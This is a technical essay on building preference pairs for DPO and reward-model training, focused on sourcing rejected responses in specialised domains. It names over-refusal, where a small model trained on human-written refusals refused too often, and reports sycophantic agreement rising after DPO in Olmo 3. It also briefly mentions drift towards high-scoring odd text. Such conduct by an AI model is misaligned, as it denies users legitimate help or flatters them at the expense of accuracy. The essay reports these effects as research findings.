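# Synthetic Dispreferred Responses as Training Data for Preference Learning in Specialised Domains

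## Preference pairs and the shortage of bad answers in specialised fields

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, divides this phase into supervised fine-tuning on good responses, preference learning on comparisons between responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome.

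Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the good responses it is given, and does not use bad ones. It minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$.

Preference learning does need bad answers, because it trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better than the other. The better one is called the chosen (or preferred) response and the other the rejected (or dispreferred) response. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. In the chosen response, a pharmacist advises against it because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and suggests asking about paracetamol. The rejected response is just as friendly and well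 organised, but tells the patient that ibuprofen is fine at the dose on the packet. SFT on the pharmacist's response would make similar text more likely, while the pair also marks a superficially similar response as worse.

### Two ways to train on pairs

Both common methods start from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

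$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "win"), $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for "lose"), and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older method fits the scores explicitly. Developers take a copy of the language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train this reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the recorded preferences. Reinforcement learning follows: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write the goal as a loss to minimise; with the sign turned round, the model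 should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second measures how far the model has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this training began, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that still scores well.

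Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the model itself:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

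The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is what *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls an implicit reward, the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

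$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the pairs in the dataset. The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares how likely a response is now with how likely it was at the start. Before the first update it equals 1 for both responses, so the difference between the two log-ratios is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that training raises the log-ratio of the pharmacist's answer to +5 and lowers that of the bad answer to −5. The difference, scaled by $\beta = 0.1$, is then 1, and the loss drops to 0.31. A log-ratio of 5 means that the response has become about 150 times as likely. For a response of 200 tokens, this requires each token to become only about 2.5% more likely on average.

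A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller change in probability produces the same drop in loss. A difference of 2 between log-ratios at $\beta = 0.5$ gives the same loss as a difference of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. Values of $\beta$ from different papers are not always directly comparable. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.1 for a small chat model, while *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) used 5 for a small mathematics model. *Limite 1B* averages the log-ratio over tokens, whereas standard DPO sums it, so its $\beta$ is on a different scale.

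For each pair, the gradient of the loss pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of each response. The $\sigma$ factor starts at one half for every pair, however absurd the rejected response, because the loss measures change from the reference model regardless of how unlikely a text was to begin with. Once the implicit reward of the chosen response is 4 higher than that of the rejected one, the $\sigma$ factor is below 0.02 and the pair has almost no further effect.

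The loss does not depend on where $y_l$ came from, so developers can use bad answers written on purpose. The last stage of the reward-model method uses on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained; any other response is off-policy. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs that developers choose. Many developers stay close to on-policy data. For example, *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of detecting security flaws in software, samples eight responses per query from the SFT model and has a judge sort them into pairs. Strictly, these responses are on-policy only at the first training step, because the model changes after that.

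Expert responses are inherently off-policy, which can also cause problems when they are used as the chosen responses. For unsafe requests, Li and colleagues first paired human-written refusals as the chosen responses with the SFT model's own replies as the rejected ones. The human refusals had very low probability under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. The team then switched to refusals that the SFT model had written under a special instruction. The model is very small, at 1.9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

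### Why the bad answers are missing

Experts write good answers as part of their work, or at least text from which a developer can derive them, but their work doesn't involve writing bad ones, such as dangerous advice from a pharmacist. An hour of expert time is also more useful when it goes into a good answer, which can serve in SFT as well as in a preference pair. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) shows that expert effort tends to go into the chosen responses. Its 5,386 pairs cover 2,243 prompts, and in 91% of them an expert wrote the chosen response. The rejected responses came from several language models whose answers the annotators had turned down.

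That arrangement requires experts to read and reject model output, which is difficult in medicine because their time is limited and legal restrictions apply. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, list limited labelled data and regulatory requirements among the constraints on adapting models to radiology. For summaries of clinical notes, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, observe that preferred text is easy to get from reference summaries, but dispreferred text is "usually not readily available". They add that privacy rules such as HIPAA, the American health-records law, make clinicians' corrections hard to collect.

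Archives also tend to keep only finished work. A hospital stores the signed discharge letter but usually has no reason to store the draft that a senior doctor corrected. Courts publish the opinion, and textbooks print the worked solution. *Thomson* (2026), on a model for specialised professional work, turns such an archive into training data by having a model invent questions that each document already answers. The document serves as the answer key, so every question has a good answer at no annotation cost, but the wrong answers must come from elsewhere. The exception is software that saves both a machine's draft and the expert's corrected version, which already form a pair.

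### Four sources of a rejected response

A rejected response can be a failure of the model in training, a failure of another model, a person's mistake, or a text that someone produced to be bad. For the warfarin question they would arise like this:

| Source | How the bad answer comes about | Synthetic negative? |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | It answers the patient's question and recommends ibuprofen | No |
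| Another model | A different model makes the same error | No |
| A person | A forum member gives the advice in good faith | No |
| Deliberate production | A model receives the pharmacist's answer and an instruction to remove the warning | Yes |

A synthetic negative is a rejected response deliberately produced to be worse than the chosen one, so only the last row qualifies. The first two are also machine-written, but they are natural failures, meaning poor responses from a model prompted to answer well.

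A model's own outputs are the easiest rejected responses to collect, but using them this way assumes that they are worse than the chosen ones. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), which describes a system that researches and writes long illustrated reports, takes its chosen responses from 8,000 human-curated work traces and its rejected responses from the model's own attempts at the same tasks. The developers treated these attempts as worse by default. That is reasonable while the model is clearly weaker than the curated traces, but less so as it improves, because some of its attempts will then be as good as the traces they are paired with.

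Scoring each candidate removes some of the guesswork from building preference pairs. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) gathers four candidate replies for each turn in mathematics tutoring dialogues: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o prompted with the grading criteria, and one each from Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters, given a generic prompt. The smallest model is included mainly to supply negatives. Each reply's score is a weighted sum of two marks, one for how far it leads the student to a correct answer and one for good teaching practice. Replies with nearly equal scores are not paired. A human tutor's reply can be rejected if another candidate scores higher.

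Human mistakes are hard to use as rejected responses because someone must first identify them as mistakes. *LLUMI* (2026) relies on votes in Reddit's mental health communities. It takes the top 2% of comments as chosen and the bottom 15% as rejected, with a gap of at least 15 points between the two, and adds replies from its own SFT model as further rejected responses. This produced only 4,390 pairs. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), which describes the peer-support dataset COPES, found downvoted comments an unreliable guide to quality and used GPT-4.1 to write the rejected responses. The two papers used votes differently, and LLUMI's wide gap probably screens out some of the noise, but a low score can still mean that a comment was late, blunt or unpopular.

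Developers who produce bad answers deliberately can choose what is wrong with them. *SALUTE* (2026) builds 19,000 pairs for the defence domain in which the rejected response is fluent and relevant but has one of several planned defects, such as a missing condition or an unsupported claim. Bad answers can also be produced without having a model write them. One method in *Thomson* extracts a graph of facts and rules from a court opinion, then uses the rules that bear on one issue as the chosen response and other rules from the same opinion as the rejected one. In its worked example, the issue is whether prosecutors have qualified immunity for investigative acts. The rejected rules are real law, but they concern the liability of a municipality and the immunity of district attorneys sued in their official capacity.

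Responses from a deliberately chosen weaker model fall between natural failures and synthetic negatives. The best-known case is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the data for the reasoning model, Qwen3-32B writes every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters, writes every rejected one. (The data for the chat model combine such pairs with others that a GPT model judged.) *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), on tutoring in African languages, similarly takes chosen responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and rejected ones from small Llama and Gemma models. The text of each rejected response is a natural failure, because the small model was answering as well as it could, but the label resembles that of a synthetic negative, because the developer inferred which response was worse from which model wrote it, and nobody compared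 the two. Usage in the literature leans towards treating these responses as natural failures. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), for example, reserves "synthetic negatives" for correct answers that its authors altered, and calls output from a weaker model "model-generated".

The distinction matters in practice because a developer who uses a weaker model chooses the gap in quality but not the errors. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on several sets of pairs. A mixed preference dataset raised its average over seven benchmarks by 3.18 percentage points, while pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised it by 0.17. Using a fixed pair of models can also teach unintended behaviour. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo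 3 model agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before it. Training only on the strong-and-weak pairs led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

### From corrupted summaries to written failures

Early preference learning had little need for synthetic bad answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that reward models were trained on people's rankings of model outputs, so the rejected responses were failures that had occurred naturally and that a person had looked at.

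The idea of producing bad text on purpose came to preference learning from work on checking summaries. In 2019 Kryściński and colleagues wanted a program, FactCC, that could detect when a summary contradicted its source. They had few labelled errors, so they made some by rule, taking sentences from news articles and swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or inserting a negation. They used these errors to train only the checker, not a model that writes summaries. In 2023 Yang and colleagues brought the idea into preference learning with RLCD, which gives one model two contrasting prompts, such as one asking for a harmless reply and one for a harmful reply. The reply to the harmful prompt is labelled as worse, and the pairs train a reward model. DPO appeared the same year and let developers train the language model directly on such pairs. Mishra and colleagues then combined deliberate errors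 with DPO for clinical summaries, using GPT models instead of rules to produce the errors.

### Preference pairs beside checkable rewards

Since then, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards has taken over much of post-training. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a program tests the result, so there is no need to compare responses. According to *Olmo 3*, most of the recent efforts to build reasoning models had left out preference learning by late 2025.

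The Olmo developers kept DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, using 200,000 prompts for the reasoning model and 259,922 for the ordinary chat model. The 32-billion-parameter chat model (version 3.1) scored 8.2 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges open-ended replies, its score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning.

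In reports from 2026, DPO on preference pairs serves either as a short stage before reinforcement learning or as a larger part of training. Prignano and colleagues distilled 5.5 million solutions from a larger model, then ran 140 DPO updates of 128 pairs each, about 18,000 pairs in all, reusing the mathematics part of Olmo 3's pairs. They followed this with 461 updates of reinforcement learning. *Thomson* describes two stages of DPO that prepare the model for two stages of reinforcement learning. The model's developers dropped SFT as a separate stage because they found that it made the model forget too much.

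The other role of preference data is to train a reward model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on NVIDIA's open models, uses checkable rewards and a reward model in the same reinforcement learning stage, then uses newly collected preference data to train a further model for chat quality. The reward model is generative, meaning it writes an assessment before it scores. NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026) explains that it uses a reward model rather than DPO for open-ended quality because the reward applies to what the model itself writes, whereas DPO would use a fixed dataset.

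In this handful of open reports, developers fairly consistently use programs to check what they can and preference data to cover the rest, though the leading companies publish less about their methods. Specialised fields often need both. *FLOORA* (2026), on a model that designs floor plans, first applies SFT to layouts that architects had edited, then combines checkable rewards with a reward model whose score is limited to the range from −1 to 1 so that it cannot outweigh the other rewards. A program can measure very few properties of a reply to someone in distress, so a developer in counselling depends much more heavily on preference pairs than one working on floor plans, and must find rejected responses for those pairs.

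## Deciding whether a rejected response adds anything to the expert response

A developer who has expert responses can train on them with SFT only. Adding preference training requires producing and checking a bad answer for every good one, then running a second stage of training. This is worth doing only if the rejected responses change the model in a way that more training on the expert responses would not.

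### The model that DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues worked out which model would minimise the DPO loss, given unlimited data and the freedom to set the probability of every response separately. For each prompt it is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the frequency of response $y$ among the chosen responses to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ is its frequency among the rejected ones. The ideal model takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by this ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

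The formula above follows from the Bradley-Terry form of the loss. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, then for any two responses $a$ and $b$, pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ occur with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the model's odds of $a$ over $b$ equal the ratio of these two frequencies. For this to hold for every $a$ and $b$, the implicit reward of each response must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant.

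An invented example shows what this means for the choice of rejected response. Suppose that a model's answers to the patient on warfarin fall into four types, and that $\beta = 1$. In the chosen data, 97% of responses are type A and 1% are each of the other types. In the first dataset, 97% of the rejected responses are blatant errors (type C) and 1% are each of the other types. The chosen-to-rejected ratio is 97 for A, 1 for B and D, and about 0.01 for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 9.7, 0.5, 0.001 and 0.3 for A to D, and dividing by their sum of 10.5 gives the second column of numbers below. The third column repeats the calculation with C and D swapped in the rejected data.

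| Answer type | Reference model | Rejected: mostly C | Rejected: mostly D | Rejected: samples from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Correct, in the pharmacist's style | 0.10 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.97 |
| B. Correct, in the assistant's usual style | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| C. Blatant error ("take as much as you like") | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| D. The model's usual subtle error ("fine at the packet dose") | 0.30 | 0.029 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

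Training with blatant errors as the rejected responses lowers the probability of the subtle error from 0.30 to 0.029, but only because A now takes up most of the probability. The ratio of B to D remains 5 to 3, so if the model returns to its usual style on a new question, it will still give the dangerous answer three times in eight. Training with the subtle error as the rejected response raises the ratio to about 160 to 1.

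The last column is also the result of ideal SFT on the chosen responses, because SFT reproduces the chosen data. At $\beta = 1$, SFT would leave the subtle error at 0.01, lower than DPO with blatant errors does. This ranking depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ratios are squared, and DPO with blatant errors brings D down to 0.0003. The ratio of 5 to 3 between B and D is the same at any $\beta$.

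Real training departs from the formula. Most datasets have one pair per prompt, so the chosen response never appears among the rejected ones, the ratio is infinite, and training stops long before it reaches the ideal. The independence assumption also fails when a developer makes the rejected response by editing the chosen one. Most importantly, a network uses the same weights for all its responses, so making a blatant error less likely may also make a similar but subtle error less likely. The formula is therefore a guide to the direct effect of the data, which generalisation can add to or work against.

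### Varying one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues then measured how much the preferred and rejected responses each matter. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had completed SFT but not preference learning. For each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. Their most sensitive measure was the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge model's bias towards long replies. The starting model scored 12.7 on it.

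When the best response was always chosen, the score ranged from 33.6 with the second-best response rejected to 36.5 with the worst rejected. When the worst response was always rejected, the score ranged from 25.8 with a low-quality response chosen to 36.5 with the best chosen. Changing the chosen responses affected the score more, even though their average reward varied by only 4.0 points between runs, compared with 5.3 for the rejected responses. A smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts showed the same pattern, with scores of 19.2 to 20.9 when the rejected response varied and 15.2 to 20.9 when the chosen response varied.

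A further experiment kept the chosen responses the same but used worse rejected ones to widen the quality gap between them. This added 0.8 points in one case and 1.4 in another. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 and 8.7 points.

A developer with expert responses usually already has the best available chosen responses, so the more useful comparison is between DPO and further SFT on the best responses alone. SFT scored 35.8 on UltraFeedback. DPO scored higher only when the rejected responses were the worst ones; with any of the other three grades, it scored between 33.6 and 34.5. DPO had a clearer advantage on other abilities. When trained on pairs of the best and worst responses, it scored 77.4 on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and 62.2 on TruthfulQA, which tests resisting common misconceptions. SFT scored 74.1 and 57.1 on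 the same tests. The two methods used different learning rates, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

These experiments provide fairly little evidence about synthetic negatives. The rejected responses were ordinary model outputs that a reward model had ranked by general quality, and a missing drug warning would hardly change an AlpacaEval 2 score. The experiments do show that once the chosen responses are good, a rejected response that is only worse in general adds little.

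### Why rejecting the model's own responses resembles SFT

The easiest way to complete a pair is to take whatever the model writes and reject it. Pan and colleagues show that, if the model writes a fresh rejected response at every step, DPO comes close to SFT. When $\beta$ is small, the $\sigma$ factor in the DPO gradient stays near its starting value of one half for every pair. The push against the rejected responses is then proportional to the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own samples, and this average is zero:

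$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The remaining gradient is $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, plus a smaller term that pulls the model back towards the reference. Intuitively, labelling every response the model writes as rejected, whether good or bad, gives no information about which ones are bad.

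The measurements roughly agree. On the smaller dataset, further SFT scored 18.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 19.0. On UltraFeedback, they scored 35.8 and 37.6, and scores on the other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

Developers can avoid the cancellation by filtering. If a checker keeps only the samples that contain a real error, the downward push applies to type D instead of everything the model says. The exact result also fails when developers sample only once, before training, as most do, because the model moves away from its old samples. *Deep-Reporter* treated the model's own attempts as worse by default, which is closer to the unfiltered case, and SFT may have been able to achieve some of what its pairs did.

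Pan and colleagues also report a result that seems to favour using the model's own responses. Replacing 10% of a high-quality dataset with pairs that included these responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4. With lower-quality chosen responses, the same change raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7. It is hard to tell whether the chosen or the rejected responses produced the gain, because the main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, but the published algorithm makes the best of eight samples the chosen response whenever it outscores the original.

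### Learning from the gap between two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the difference between two responses can provide a useful training signal even when the better one is no better than what the model already writes. If DPO could only pull a model towards its chosen responses, training on pairs of poor responses would make a good model worse.

The simplest demonstration uses the number of bold section headings per response. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially averaged 5.9. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. No response in the data had close to 81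 headings, so the model had extrapolated along the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The formula for the ideal model cannot produce this extrapolation because it does not account for similarity between responses.

A larger experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model as Pan's. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote the chosen responses and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones. The average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. In a separate test on pairs from older, weaker models, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

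The paper supports the idea with a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle to the true direction. Call this cosine $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that provides the chosen labels, and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker teacher that provides the rejected ones. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The part of that difference that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however poor both are. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student is very likely to improve if

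$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction perpendicular to the truth (its error), and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. With $\alpha_c = 0.4$ and $\alpha_r = 0.2$, the left side is 0.072 for a student at 0.8 and about 0.02 for one at 0.95, so a better student gains less from the same gap. The right side is usually small, because unrelated errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. It grows when the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in a way the student already overdoes, such as when a wordy model is trained on pairs in which the longer answer always wins.

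*Olmo 3* relied on this idea when imitation stopped working. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made its reasoning model worse, but the same traces became useful again when paired with much poorer ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. Qwen3-32B was stronger than the model in training, so the experiment does not test whether weak chosen responses suffice. It is arguably closer to the situation of a developer with expert responses, which may be better than the model's own and still do harm as further SFT data.

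Other attempts to use the gap have worked less well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on response pairs from several fixed combinations of a larger and a smaller model. The average score over four benchmarks fell by 0.14 percentage points, compared with a gain of 4.80 for a dataset that used many models and a judge. The paper attributes this result to style. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was the longer one more than 80% of the time. In an OLMo pair with almost no length difference, a simple classifier given only formatting could still tell chosen from rejected answers to maths problems. It scored 83% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and 100% on another pair of models.

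If a habit appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a guess based on that habit alone is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$. Suppose pharmacists use bullet points in 10% of answers and a model uses them in 90%. A guess based on bullet points is then right 90% of the time, and DPO can reduce its loss considerably without learning any pharmacology. Such a surface property is called a shortcut feature. A dataset in which experts write every chosen response and one model writes every rejected response is about as exposed to shortcut features as a dataset can be. Mixing several models on each side, without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models the paper tested, though the average remained well below that from the judged data.

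It is unclear why fixed pairs worked in one paper and failed in the other. The generators, the prompts and most of the trained models differed, and the original recipe also worked on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined what the gap consists of in mathematics. They sampled solutions from one model, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected responses. Preferring correct over incorrect solutions did best, raising the score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. But every combination beat the starting model, even preferring incorrect over correct, and the lowest score was 71.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. An equally plausible reading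 is that a point or so of the gain comes from further training of almost any kind. The formula for the ideal model predicts no change when both responses are correct and come from the same model. Training on reversed pairs is an easy way to test whether further training alone raises the score, and in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* it lowered the score from 63.9 to 63.2.

### Four clinical tasks

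Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO in a specialised field in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They trained Llama 3 and Mistral models (7 to 8 billion parameters) first with SFT and then with DPO, on fewer than 5,000 examples per task. Both stages used the same prompts and chosen responses.

| Task and measure | Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 3, SFT → DPO | Mistral, SFT → DPO |
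|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection (F1) | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Answer open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | Answer key | A random wrong option from the original exam | 28% → 36% | 33% → 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note (1 to 5) | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | Physician's decision | The other option | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.52 or 0.58 → 0.66 |
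| Decide whether the message is urgent (F1) | Physician's decision | The other option | 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The paper gives two values for Mistral after SFT on the fourth task, one in the abstract and one in the results.

The exam questions are the closest match to synthetic negatives because experts write the wrong answers on purpose, and a good distractor tempts people who half know the subject. DPO on these distractors added 8 percentage points for one model and 7 for the other, with at least two physicians grading each answer. DPO did not improve performance on recognising an infection, a task with an explicit criterion on which SFT already reached 0.97 or more.

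Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, whereas negative examples help a model recognise more complex patterns. Their design cannot establish this, because DPO started from the finished SFT model and so added both more training and a further search over learning rates and values of $\beta$. No group received more SFT instead of DPO, or DPO with a different kind of rejected response.

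The triage results give a specific reason to doubt that the rejected response adds anything. When there are only two possible labels, the chosen label determines the rejected one, so the rejected response contains no new information. SFT on "physician" also lowers the probability of "medical assistant". Yet Llama 3's score for deciding who should answer rose from 0.58 to 0.74, one of the largest gains in the study. The change of objective or the extra round of tuning must have produced this gain, and could also have produced part of the gain on the exam questions. However, the researchers chose the length of SFT based on when validation error stopped falling, so more SFT would probably not have added much.

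An exam distractor adds information that the answer key lacks, because it shows which wrong diagnosis is tempting. Comparing distractors with wrong options from unrelated questions, keeping everything else the same, would measure the value of that information. The summarisation gain is even harder to interpret because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results. In peer support, the written negatives in the COPES dataset brought only a small gain over SFT, so DPO cannot be relied on for large gains.

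### How bad the rejected response should be

A rejected response can be too close to the chosen one or too far from it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from a strong sibling (14 or 32 billion). In those runs, the probability of the chosen responses fell along with that of the rejected ones, an effect known as likelihood displacement. The paper's explanation is that training makes good behaviour less likely when both responses are much better than the model's own.

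The same comparison found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered little once it had reached the level of the model in training. Different measures may explain why this seems to contradict Pan's result. As the chosen responses in Pan's UltraFeedback runs improved from low to best, AlpacaEval 2 rose by almost 11 points, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by about 1. The two papers largely agree that making the rejected responses worse brings little once the gap between them and the chosen responses is wide enough.

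Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that a very poor rejected response can even do worse than a moderately poor one. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from the model in training, scored them with a reward model, and picked out responses at fixed distances from the mean. With the best response always chosen, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached these length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2:

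| Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 43.1 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 48.1 |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 47.8 |
| At the mean | 47.7 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 38.1 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 25.9 |

When the chosen response was the best one, a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models that Xiao and colleagues tested. For one of these models, results varied little between that point and the mean, but dropped steeply when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one. Pairing the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but mediocre results, which suggests that the pairs were too easy to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues take the worst of five random samples as a practical substitute for estimating the distribution. This may explain why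 the worst responses did well in Pan's experiments, where there were only five to choose from.

A wide gap between chosen and rejected responses may help more with tasks outside the training data. Lee and colleagues kept the rejected responses fixed and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Results in mathematics, which the training data covered, barely changed, while results in science and programming improved steadily. The chosen responses also got better as the gap grew, so either change could explain the improvement. In another test, they trained on only the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps, out of 16,500. Results on hard mathematics problems were within 0.65 percentage points of those from training on the full set.

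These thresholds all measure gaps in general quality, so none carries over directly to a near-miss negative, a synthetic negative that resembles a good response except for one chosen defect. The friendly, well-organised answer that tells the warfarin patient to take ibuprofen could score almost as well as the pharmacist's on such a scale, although the difference could put the patient in hospital. Small gaps in the experiments above often meant that neither response was clearly better, but in a near-miss pair an expert can say exactly which is better and why. The relevant gap is therefore in the property the developer wants to change.

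### When to build the pairs

For a developer who already has expert responses, this evidence favours starting with SFT and adding pairs only against an error that SFT leaves behind. In practice:

1. Run SFT until results on held-out prompts stop improving. Then have experts read a sample of the model's answers and count the errors by type. If the errors are rare, or if more expert responses are still improving the results, spend the effort on the chosen side.
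2. If the model keeps making a recognisable error alongside correct answers, as with type D in the example, build pairs whose rejected responses contain that error. Leave out blunders that the model hardly ever makes.
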